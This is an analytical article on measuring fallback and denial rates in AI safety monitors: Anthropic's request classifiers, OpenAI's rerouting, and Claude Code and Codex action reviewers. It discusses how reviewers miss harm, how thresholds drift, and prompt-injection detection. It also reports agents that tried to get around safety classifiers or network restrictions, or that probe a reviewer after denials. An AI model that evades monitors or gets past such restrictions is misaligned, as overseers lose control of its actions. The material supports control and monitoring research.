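| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures differ partly because they use different units. Let q be the probability that the classifiers flag a single request, and suppose that requests are independent. The probability that they flag none of the n requests in a session is (1 − q)^n. The share of sessions with at least one fallback is therefore:

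session rate = 1 − (1 − q)^n

A session rate of 5% means 5% of requests if each session contains one request, about 0.5% if it contains 10, and about 0.1% if it contains 50. Likewise, if each task in Agents' Last Exam involved 50 separate checks, flagging fewer than 1% of them would be enough to affect 35% of tasks.

The difference in units cannot fully explain the gap between the two rates. If the tasks in the Intelligence Index were single requests, and ordinary sessions contained 10 requests of the same kind, a rate of 8% per request would produce a fallback in about 57% of sessions. The actual figure was under 5%, so ordinary requests must have been much less likely to trigger the classifiers. The probable reason, according to the article, is that most of the fallbacks in the index came from science questions.

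The 35% for Agents' Last Exam is also uncertain. The article gives a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple weighted average of the other two, Opus took over on only about 15% of tasks. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

The fallback count also depends on how users reach the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to Opus automatically unless the user has turned this off. Through the API, which developers use to connect their own software, a flagged request fails unless the developer has set up a fallback. Without one, the developer will record a fallback rate of zero, however often the classifiers fire. Even in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, evaluators had to search a separate log entry to find the switch to another model,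 because it was not shown in the answer.

Requests in the same conversation are not independent, either. Anthropic explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so the same typed question can pass in one conversation and fall back in another. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The original request is still in the conversation and may then trigger another fallback.

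An operator could correctly report a fallback rate of 0.5%, 5.1% or 9.5% for the same service with the same settings, depending on what the operator counts. Suppose every session has 20 requests, the classifiers flag 0.5% of the requests that reach the stronger model, and nobody switches back after a fallback. About 9.5% of sessions will contain a fallback. The weaker model will answer about 5.1% of all requests, because it also handles the harmless requests that follow a flagged one.

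Because a session can be flagged more than once, a change in how users respond to the first fallback could alter the rate of flagged requests without changing the rate of affected sessions. For example, 100 flags across 1,000 sessions of 20 requests each would affect about 95 sessions if the flags were independent, but only 25 if users kept returning to the stronger model and triggered four flags in each affected session.

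### Accounts as the unit: OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI had used a similar fallback four months earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its internal safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

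OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". It warned that the monitors could also flag legitimate work and activity unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) told developers and security professionals that the measures might affect them "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". OpenAI gave no number and didn't define traffic, so readers can't compare its expectation with Anthropic's 5% of sessions.

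The two systems also made decisions at different levels. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a document on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a two-stage monitor that first searches broadly for cybersecurity content and then uses a reasoning model to classify it. OpenAI also tracked each account's total risk over time, using strikes and expert reviews. Users who lost access to the model could regain it by verifying their identity.

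A rule that restricts whole accounts can divert many harmless requests. Suppose a company restricts one account in 1,000, and these accounts send 20 times as many requests as the average account. About 2% of all requests will then go to the weaker model. If only one in 20 requests from the restricted accounts looks suspicious, checking requests individually would divert only those, or about 0.1% of all requests. The fallback rate could fall by a factor of 20 with no change in users' behaviour, although the new rule might also divert isolated requests from other accounts.

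Restrictions can also rise because strikes accumulate. If the company restricts an account after three strikes and strikes never expire, few accounts will reach three in the first week. More will reach three every month, even if people behave exactly as they did at the start. An operator who sees this slow rise should compare accounts of the same age before concluding that misuse is growing.

OpenAI planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. By 2 June 2026 it had withdrawn both models from Codex, its coding agent, for ChatGPT subscribers, and KenkoGeek (2026) was asking on OpenAI's developer forum for the newer one back. For more recent models on the API, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a different response, in which OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews activity that meets certain thresholds. A customer who tracked only reroutings could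 miss these limits.

### When nobody has touched the threshold

A threshold can become wrong even if its value stays the same. The most obvious cause is a new version of the monitor. Suppose a monitor scores a million actions a month, and a score of 0.50 or higher triggers a fallback. 4,000 actions reach that threshold, and another 3,000 score between 0.45 and 0.50. An update then adds 0.05 to every score. The fallback rate rises from 0.4% to 0.7%, although neither the threshold nor the monitor's ranking of the actions has changed.

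In this simple case, the operator can restore the old rate by moving the threshold to 0.55. If the update changes the order of the actions, the operator can still find a threshold that gives 0.4%, but the monitor will flag different actions.

Scores can also drift without an update. If the monitor reads the whole conversation, longer sessions and larger files give it more material that might look suspicious. If the operator rents the monitor from another company, the supplier may replace the model behind it without changing its name. Operators should therefore record the exact version of the monitor, its instructions and the material it receives, as well as the threshold.

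Lowering the threshold means that actions with scores between the new value and the old one also go to the fallback. The fallback rate barely changes if few actions score in that range, but if thousands have almost the same score, a very small adjustment can send them all to the fallback.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, encountered this problem with models that look for glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. About 3% of the 101,442 images in their dataset showed the disease. In one group of methods, the model estimated its own uncertainty and passed an image to a human expert if the estimate exceeded a threshold. They lowered this threshold in 200 steps and recorded the deferral rate at each.

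Small changes to the threshold sometimes made the rate jump to 100%. The models were overconfident, so their uncertainty estimates were bunched near zero and a single step could pass nearly all the remaining images. One type of model produced such small estimates that finer steps would have meant adjusting the threshold's fourth or fifth decimal place.

The study also tested models that learn during training when to defer. These have no threshold to adjust afterwards, so the developer sets a penalty for deferring and retrains the model for each new value. Small changes in the penalty produced large differences in the deferral rate, especially when the researchers added blur or noise to the images. In one method, lowering the penalty sometimes led to fewer deferrals.

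A monitor for AI agents may behave differently from a glaucoma model, but its operator can check for the same weakness. Before choosing a threshold, the operator can use stored actions to plot the fallback rate at every possible value. It is a bad idea to set the threshold where the curve is steep, because a slight drift in scores would cause a large jump in fallbacks. Monitors that give whole-number scores from 0 to 10 need particular care, because moving the threshold from 3 to 2 adds every action with a score of 2 to the fallbacks, and there may be no setting in between.

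Recalibrating the scores is unlikely to fix a ranking problem. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested this with a model that marks blood vessels in retinal images and refers uncertain pixels to a person. The study used temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the log-odds of each prediction by a constant T. With T at 1.35, one of the values in the study, a 90% prediction becomes about 84%, but the predictions stay in the same order.

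The adjustment left the uncertainty scores exactly as good at separating wrong pixels from correct ones, and deferral did not remove more errors. The experiment used only 20 test images, and the probabilities were already fairly accurate, so there was little to correct. But the result also holds mathematically for any method that preserves the order of all cases, because the system will then select the same cases as before at any given fallback rate.

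Rescaling the scores can still change the rate if the operator keeps the threshold fixed, as in the first section's example. An operator who sets the threshold based on costs still needs calibrated scores.

Maganti also criticizes a single fixed threshold for deferring very little on easy images and too much on hard ones. The study's alternative sets a new threshold for each image so that it always defers the same share of pixels. With one of the two ways of estimating uncertainty, the fixed threshold deferred 33.4% of pixels and reduced the error rate among the rest by 26.5%, while the per-image thresholds deferred 25.0% and reduced it by 42.4%.

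A constant share suits an operator with a limited number of reviewers, but it makes the fallback rate useless as a warning, because the system will defer 25% whether or not an attack is under way. The operator would have to track the threshold instead, since a threshold that keeps rising means suspicion scores are rising too.

### Replaying stored traffic

An operator can test whether a settings change caused a rise in fallbacks by running the same stored traffic through the old and new versions. The requests are identical, so any difference comes from the settings. To do this properly, the operator has to save everything the monitor read at the time, including files and earlier messages, and keep a working copy of the old monitor.

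It helps to replay traffic from both before and after the rise. In this invented example, the operator changed the settings at the end of June, and the share of flagged requests rose from 0.40% in June to 0.90% in July.

| Traffic | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| June | 0.40% | 0.70% |
| July | 0.50% | 0.90% |

The new settings raise the rate in both months, by 0.30 points on June's traffic and 0.40 on July's. The old settings would also have flagged slightly more requests in July than in June, so the traffic changed too. If the replay had given the same rate under both settings, the operator could have ruled out the new settings as the cause and looked at the work or the agent instead.

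The individual decisions contain more information than the totals. Suppose June's traffic has 100,000 requests. The old settings flag 400 and the new ones flag 700, and both flag 350 of the same requests. The update has added 350 flags and removed 50. Reviewers can learn most about its effect by reading the 400 requests whose decisions changed.

A lower threshold cannot remove flags, but 50 flags disappeared, so the monitor must also have started scoring requests differently. An operator told that "only the threshold changed" would know from those 50 flags that this was wrong.

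A monitor built on a language model may give the same request different scores on different runs, so the operator should replay the traffic twice under the old settings to see how many decisions change by chance. If two settings are equally strict, the changed decisions should split about evenly between added and removed flags. If 400 decisions change independently, about 200 should be added flags, with a standard deviation of 10, so chance is very unlikely to explain 350.

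If the operator changed several things at once, they can use the replay to test each change separately. They might run the new monitor with a threshold that gives the old rate on June's traffic, then run it again with the new threshold. The first run shows how the monitor's ranking has changed, and the second shows the effect of the stricter threshold.

Privacy rules limit how far back a replay can go. Anthropic requires all traffic on models as capable as Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days, partly to help reduce false positives, and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. On 1 July, it could still have replayed requests from launch day through the new cybersecurity classifier. By 7 August, it would normally have had nothing from before 8 July. Storage also has drawbacks for users. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of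 Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's private questions.

A replay is most reliable up to the first decision that differs. If the old monitor sent a step to the weaker model, the rest of the record depends on that model's answer. Under the new settings, the stronger model might have continued and done something else. With an agent that takes hundreds of actions, the later part of the record may differ greatly from what would have happened. Comparing only the first flag in each session reduces this problem.

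Stored traffic also leaves out requests that people stopped sending. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research because of the fallbacks, so some biologists have probably stopped using it. If they return when the settings are loosened, the number of fallbacks in live use may fall by less than a replay predicts.

A replay cannot show whether the old setting was right. If a new classifier removes 85% of biology fallbacks, the old classifier may have been too strict or the new one may be too lax. Anthropic checked that its retrained classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and ambiguous research, but did not publish a detection rate.

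To settle the question, someone has to judge the requests whose treatment changed, which can be difficult even for an expert. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A reviewer who saw a request for help with similar work could not tell from the request alone whether the person wanted to make a drug or a poison.

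## When the agent's own actions are screened: Claude Code and Codex

Fable 5's classifiers screen what users ask for. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, can run with a reviewer that screens the agent's own actions before it takes them. These are the closest public cases to AI control, because the agent, rather than the user, is under suspicion.

Anthropic tuned Claude Code's reviewer to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and OpenAI warns that Codex's reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. The published figures therefore measure how often a reviewer stops an ordinary agent, and we can't infer from them how well it would stop a hostile one.

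### Two stages of review

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves most commands and file changes. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside its project without review. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go through two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no to blocking the action. Its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
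2. If the filter flags the action, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

When the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

A denial works much like resampling, since the same agent has to produce another action. But after a denial the agent knows what the reviewer rejected, whereas in resampling the context stays the same. The switch to a human is closer to deferral, although the agent still does the work after the person makes the decision.

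In March 2026, Anthropic reported error rates for 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first-stage filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, but the second stage cleared most of those flags, so only 0.4% of harmless actions were blocked. An operator who counted flags would report a rate about 21 times as high as one who counted blocked actions.

The second stage also lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused at the time or somebody had flagged later. The filter alone missed 6.6%, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The false positive rate is known far more precisely, at roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

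These figures may be out of date. Anthropic has since replaced the default reviewer model with a newer one and added rules about what to block, so users may see more denials after updating Claude Code.

Claude Code also denies an action when Anthropic's servers return no verdict on it, according to Anthropic's documentation. If this happened to 1% of reviewed actions, the denial rate would rise from 0.4% to about 1.4% without any change in the agent or its work. An operator should count these denials separately from those based on a real verdict. The two kinds have different messages, and only a real verdict names a rule, such as "Production Deploy".

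### Three rates from one snapshot

Codex normally works in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network. It must request approval to do anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review switched on, a separate agent answers these requests in place of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

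| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denials per reviewed action | 7 ÷ 720 | 0.97% |
| Denials per action | 7 ÷ 10,000 | 0.07% |
| Stops for the user per action | 3 ÷ 10,000 | 0.03% |

"The fallback rate" could refer to any of these, and the largest is more than 30 times the smallest. OpenAI says the snapshot is illustrative and that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's settings.

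The choice of denominator also affects whether the denial rate appears to change. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users to widen the sandbox slightly if too many mundane actions need review. Suppose a company does this and 360 of the 713 approved requests no longer need review. The reviewer still denies the same seven requests, but they are now 1.94% of what it reviews, double the earlier rate. They are still 0.07% of all actions.

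Claude Code has a setting with the opposite effect. It sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, including those the user's own rules would have approved. This adds many routine commands to the reviewed actions, so the share denied could fall even as the number of denials rose.

The gap between Codex's 0.97% and auto mode's 0.4% also doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is stricter. The Codex figure includes correct denials and covers only requests to leave the sandbox, which are likely to be riskier than the average command in Claude Code.

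### Streaks of denials

Suppose auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent. The probability that it blocks three harmless actions in a row is 0.004 × 0.004 × 0.004, or 6.4 in 100 million. A company whose agents took ten million reviewed actions would expect fewer than one such streak. If streaks are more common than that, they must have a cause that lasts from one action to the next.

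A streak of denials may come from a rule that doesn't fit the task. By default, the classifier trusts only the agent's working directory and the online repositories already linked to it. A company's own storage therefore counts as external, and an agent that has to upload ten files there may be denied repeatedly. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. Streaks can also happen because a user's approval normally covers a single action, and the next similar one may be blocked again.

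The other possible cause is that the agent keeps trying to reach the same result. It may be strongly driven to finish the task, or it may be deliberately testing the reviewer.

Either cause makes streaks far more likely. If the chance of a denial is 0.4% at first but 50% after each denial, the probability of three in a row is 0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 1,000, which is about 16,000 times the probability if mistakes were independent.

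Persistent agents appear to be rare. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (model outputs) and aimed to complete the user's task. Auto mode's false positive rate is at least 40 times higher, although it is measured per reviewed action rather than per completion, and monitoring may have missed some attempts. A badly fitting rule is therefore a better first guess than a persistent agent.

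The operator can check this guess by sorting the denials by rule and destination. If the same rule blocks many users' agents from the same internal server, and the denials stop when an administrator adds that server to the trusted list, the rule was the problem. If a single agent keeps trying different ways to get a result that the reviewer has already refused, the operator should investigate the agent. Both can happen at once, because an agent blocked by a badly fitting rule may try to work around it.

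Reaching the limit of 20 denials per session is weaker evidence than a streak, because a very long session can reach it by chance. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would collect 20 false denials in about 5,000 harmless actions. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Old denials drop out of that window, so they don't accumulate over a long session. An operator who sees more switches to a human should check which limit caused them.

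Anthropic has also changed what happens when an unattended session reaches its denial limit. Originally, the session ended. According to the current documentation, the action now stays blocked but the agent keeps working. A conflict that once produced three denials and ended the session could now produce dozens, which would raise the number of denials without increasing the number of sessions affected.

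### Longer sessions

Longer tasks alone raise a rate per session, as the first section explained. If false denials are independent and occur at a rate of 0.4%, the formula for session rates gives these shares:

| Reviewed actions per session | Sessions with a false denial |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2% |
| 26 | 10% |
| 52 | 19% |
| 200 | 55% |

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, gives one of the few figures from a customer. It reports that at Gusto, a technology company for small businesses, roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial. The article presents this as evidence that the classifier has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks. How to interpret the figure depends partly on how long the sessions were.

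The 10% alone cannot support that conclusion. At Anthropic's false positive rate, false denials could produce the whole figure if Gusto's sessions averaged about 26 reviewed actions. If they averaged five, false denials would explain only about two percentage points, and the rest would have to come from correct denials or a higher false positive rate. One Gusto engineer said the classifier was right when it stopped him, but it would take a graded sample of denials to know how typical that was.

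Averages can also hide a few very long sessions. The same Gusto engineer works in bursts of about 20 minutes, while an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running from 10 PM to 5 AM. Suppose 90% of a company's sessions have 10 reviewed actions and 10% have 200. About 9% of all sessions will contain a false denial. If long sessions become 20% of the total, that share rises to 14%.

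Auto mode itself encourages this growth. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which makes long tasks more practical. A company whose session rate rises after it adopts auto mode may simply be giving its agents bigger jobs.

To check, the operator can divide denials by reviewed actions. If that rate is flat while the session rate rises, longer sessions are the likely explanation.

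### A false positive rate 50 times as high

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In each, the user's goal was clear, but the agent had to work out which items it was allowed to act on. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people had jobs with similar names.

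The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 111 of them stayed within the user's permission. Auto mode blocked 22 of those 111, a false positive rate of 19.8%, which is about 50 times Anthropic's figure of 0.4%. Some of the 111 were types of action that auto mode allows without review. Among those the classifier reviewed, the false positive rate was 31.9%.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's. Most actions in everyday programming are plainly allowed and easy to classify. In the test, permitted and forbidden targets were close to each other, so most decisions were hard.

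As with the hard cases in the first section, the average block rate can be low even when the rate on a small part of the work is much higher. If 1% of harmless actions are ambiguous and the classifier blocks 20% of those, these blocks add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall block rate for harmless actions.

Denials also become less informative on work like this. The classifier blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it reviewed and 29.7% of the forbidden ones. About 55% of its denials were correct, but 57% of the actions it reviewed were forbidden, so across the whole test a denial was almost no evidence of whether the agent had exceeded its permission. An operator who moved an agent to similar tasks would get many more denials and learn less from each.

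The false positive rate was also higher in high-risk settings, such as systems in live use (34.8%), than in low-risk ones, such as a queue of development jobs (9.2%). A company that moves an agent from test systems to live ones should therefore expect more false denials.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the test was small and used artificial systems. Thirteen of the 22 false positives came from requests to restart services. The agent often retried a blocked command, and each retry counted as another action and another false positive. An operator can remove this effect by also counting the distinct commands the reviewer blocked. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode blocked 3.9% of a different set of harmless tasks, though the study used another reviewer model and counted tasks instead of actions.

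### Human approval as the yardstick

To calculate a false positive rate, somebody has to decide which actions were harmless, and OpenAI used its employees' decisions. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% were false alarms only if the users were right to approve them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and during each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

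Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, all of them dangerous. These commands made up 85% of everything it blocked. If Anthropic had judged the blocks by the testers' approval, it would have counted all 800 as false positives.

The testers were probably less careful than people protecting their own work, because they were in an environment built for the study. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But real users also approve nearly all permission prompts in Claude Code (97%, according to Anthropic). Most of those requests are probably safe, but such a high rate suggests that many people approve out of habit.

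This can distort OpenAI's kind of measurement even if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose users approve 1,000 requests, five of which are dangerous, and a reviewer denies nine, including four of the dangerous ones. Measured against the users' decisions, the reviewer's false positive rate is 0.9%. The true rate is five of the 995 safe requests, or about 0.5%. If an update lets the reviewer catch the fifth dangerous request as well, its measured false positive rate will rise to 1.0% even though the reviewer has improved.

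The human decisions used as a baseline can also change during a session. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Measured against those decisions, the same reviewer would therefore seem to raise more false alarms in longer sessions.

Tired users make both the measurement and the fallback less reliable. After three denials in a row, auto mode hands the decision to a person, who may approve a dangerous action that the classifier had correctly blocked. People may pay more attention when such requests are rare, but Anthropic's study tested frequent prompts, so we can't tell from it whether they do.

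Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. An operator who needs reliable labels could therefore ask reviewers to judge a small sample of actions when they aren't busy with their own work and can see the user's instructions. Ji and colleagues avoided relying on live approvals by defining in advance which items each request covered. They used a language model to apply those definitions to the agent's actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

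## When the reviewer or the substitute is weaker than the agent

Suppose an operator replaces a coding agent with a stronger model but keeps the same trusted model as its monitor and substitute. The wider capability gap can affect the fallback rate in three ways.

The first section covered two of these. The monitor may flag sound work that it cannot follow, which raises the rate. For example, the new agent might speed up a build by editing generated files directly, and the monitor might flag this as tampering. The monitor may also miss harmful work that looks sound, which lowers the rate slightly.

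The trusted model can also create extra work if it takes over a step and does it badly. The agent then has to repair the damage, and a repair such as undoing a database change can look riskier than ordinary work. If the monitor flags the repair, the trusted model takes over again and may make another mistake.

Suppose 30% of the trusted model's steps need repair, each repair takes five actions, and the monitor flags 10% of those actions. Each fallback causes 0.3 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.15 further fallbacks on average. Those cause more in turn, so each original fallback leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.15), or about 1.18, including itself. If the new agent's work is complex enough that 60% of the steps need repair and each repair takes ten actions, the total is 2.5.

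The table applies these effects separately to the invented deployment from the first section, which has a million actions and 4,083 fallbacks a month.

| Effect of the upgrade | Change in monthly fallbacks |
|---|---|
| Monitor flags unfamiliar harmless work (false positive rate rises from 0.4% to 0.5%) | +1,000 |
| Monitor passes unfamiliar harmless work (false positive rate falls from 0.4% to 0.3%) | −1,000 |
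| Monitor misses more harm (detection rate falls from 83% to 40%) | −43 |
| Each fallback causes 0.15 more | +720 |

A wider gap therefore predicts no single direction. The result depends mostly on how the monitor treats harmless work it does not understand.

### Errors that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of both the models answering questions and the models judging the answers. Fifteen language models answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each model then judged answers from all 15 without seeing the correct solutions.

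Stronger models' errors were harder to detect. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong math answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

This can make a falling rejection rate misleading. Suppose the weaker model gets 40% of its answers wrong, the stronger one gets 20% wrong, and the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers from either. With the detection rates above, the verifier rejects about 33% of the weaker model's answers and 11% of the stronger one's. But wrong answers that pass rise from 12.8% to 16.6% of all answers, even though the stronger model makes half as many mistakes.

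The study gives less support to the idea that a stronger model's sound work looks suspicious. Verifiers accepted correct answers from stronger models slightly more often than those from weaker ones. But they rejected more correct answers on harder problems, often because they tried to solve the problem themselves and got it wrong. This mistake was involved in 39.1% of the false rejections on the hard problems.

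If the same is true of AI agents, an upgrade may cause few extra false alarms on the old tasks but many more once the operator assigns harder ones. The harder tasks and the capability gap would then together cause the rise.

These results may not carry over to AI control. The models were making honest mistakes on problems with definite answers, and much stronger models have since appeared. A model hiding sabotage might be easier or harder to catch.

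### What the substitute costs

In the Agents' Last Exam results in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5's pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Claude Opus 4.8 and 22.8% on tasks it answered itself. This difference of 5.2 percentage points seems to directly measure how much worse the substitute is.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) also tested Opus 4.8 alone, using the same coding tool, Claude Code. It counted a task as passed only if it received full credit.

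| Difficulty | Fable 5, including diverted tasks | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (67 tasks) | 34.3% | 26.9% |
| Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | 20.9% | 10.9% |
| Last-Exam (38 tasks) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overall | 22.0% | 15.8% |

Opus was clearly weaker overall, but how much this matters depends on the task. Neither configuration passed any of the hardest tasks, so a fallback on those tasks could not lower the pass rate.

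The 5.2-point difference doesn't cleanly measure the harm done by diversion, because the classifiers mostly selected science questions and scores in Agents' Last Exam vary widely by subject. Average scores range from below 25% in education to between about 55% and 85% in computational mathematics.

The published averages don't show whether Fable 5 would have passed 15% or 30% of the diverted tasks without its classifiers. Diversion lowered the score by about 12 points if the rate would have been 30%, and not at all if it would have been 15%.

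Some tasks also switched models partway through, so Fable 5 may have done part of the work counted in the 17.6%. That could be why this figure is higher than the 15.8% Opus achieved alone, but the diverted tasks may instead have been easier for Opus.

The sample is also small. The public set has about 150 tasks, and the overall pass rates imply that Opus took over on about 23 of them, so 5.2 points is about one task. Even if the reported diversion rate of 35% is right, 5.2 points is fewer than three tasks.

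Comparing the same tasks before and after a change in the safeguards avoids the selection problem. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* makes this comparison on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, using scores from before and after Anthropic re-released the model with a stricter classifier. Fable 5's score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, while Opus 4.8 alone scored 45.3%. Almost all of the loss was in debugging from system records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On a separate set of agent tasks, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

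For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 because the classifiers reliably send that work to Opus. Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 without those safeguards, scores far higher than Opus on tests such as exploit development. Users therefore gain little from an upgrade on work that nearly always falls back to a weaker model.

These results support only the first part of the repair effect, that a weaker substitute does worse work. None of these tests measured whether the worse work led to further fallbacks. The gap also changes with each release, and Claude Opus 5.5 now leads Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard with 38.2%.

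### When more deferral does not help

Sending more flagged cases to a weak model may not make the system safer. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, studied this with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a model's input to redirect the model. Three fast detectors screened 47,611 inputs and passed the uncertain ones to a language model for a final decision.

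To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer. It then blocked between 40.6% and 45.8% of harmless inputs, depending on the detector.

The reviewer was better than the detectors at telling attacks from harmless inputs, but Lan and colleagues had set its threshold to avoid missing attacks. On the data used to set that threshold, it caught every attack but also flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs, so deferring to a reviewer like this is almost the same as blocking everything.

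With a more ordinary threshold, the reviewer flagged 13.0% of harmless inputs in the main test but missed 17.1% of attacks. No threshold would have kept both error rates low. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reviewer would have caught only 8.4% of attacks. Because 88% of the test inputs were attacks, the share of inputs sent for review would probably be very different in ordinary use.

More deferral also gave mixed results in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The study tested small models that look for false or unsupported statements in 9,852 pieces of text. The best model passed the cases it was least sure about to the second best, which could pass some on to a third. Deferral in AI control similarly gives difficult steps to a weaker model.

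On three of the five types of error, deferring improved balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of sound texts accepted) by 1.9 to 3.3 points. The gain peaked when the best model deferred on 20 to 30% of cases, and declined beyond that. It was only 0.7 points for texts that broke explicit instructions, and for logical contradictions it was best not to defer at all.

A second opinion from a weaker model helps only if that model is right more often than the stronger one in the cases where the stronger one is unsure. An operator should therefore test the trusted model on flagged steps, not just on ordinary work, before lowering the threshold so that more steps go to it.

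### Crossing old and new agents with old and new monitors

To find out whether a capability gap caused a rise, the operator can test all four combinations of the two agents and two monitors on the same tasks. The agents should work in an isolated test environment, and the monitors should record scores without triggering fallbacks. Both monitors can then score the same stored runs, so the operator only has to run each agent once per task, plus repeats to measure chance variation.

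The monitors' thresholds must be comparable, because two equally accurate monitors can have very different flag rates. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the small judge pplx and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had almost identical balanced accuracy. pplx wrongly flagged 3.2% of sound texts and missed 31.5% of errors, while GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged 28.8% and missed 5.9%. On that dataset, replacing pplx with GPT-6 Sol would have raised the overall flag rate from about 26% to 52%.

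In this invented example, the operator has set both thresholds to flag 0.40% of the old agent's actions.

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| New agent | 0.80% | 0.45% |

Upgrading the agent doubles the flag rate with the old monitor but raises it by only an eighth with the new one. Most of the rise therefore depends on using the old monitor, as the capability gap explanation predicts. If the new monitor had also flagged 0.80%, the new agent would probably be acting in ways that both monitors rate as suspicious.

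The new monitor could also have a low rate because it misses harm. A stronger reviewer can check this by regrading the old monitor's flags. Suppose the old monitor flagged 800 of the new agent's 100,000 actions. If the reviewer clears 790 of those, most of the extra flags were false alarms. If it confirms 300 as harmful, the new agent is misbehaving, and the operator has to find out how many of the 300 the new monitor caught.

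Regrading flags cannot reveal harmful actions that neither monitor flagged. To find those, the operator needs a sample of unflagged actions and a set of known failures. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the failures must come from the model under review, because a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the errors its own generator tends to make. A monitor's detection rate on the old agent's failures may therefore be a poor predictor of its detection rate on the new agent's.

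The operator should also add some of the harder tasks that only the new agent receives. If the false positive rate rises on those but not on the shared tasks, the new workload is part of the cause.

To measure the repair effect, the operator can repeat the new agent's runs with fallbacks on. If sessions contain many more flags than they did without fallbacks, and the extra flags appear while the agent is fixing the trusted model's work, the substitute is causing them. A persistent agent can also produce clusters of flags, so the operator has to check what the agent was trying to repair.

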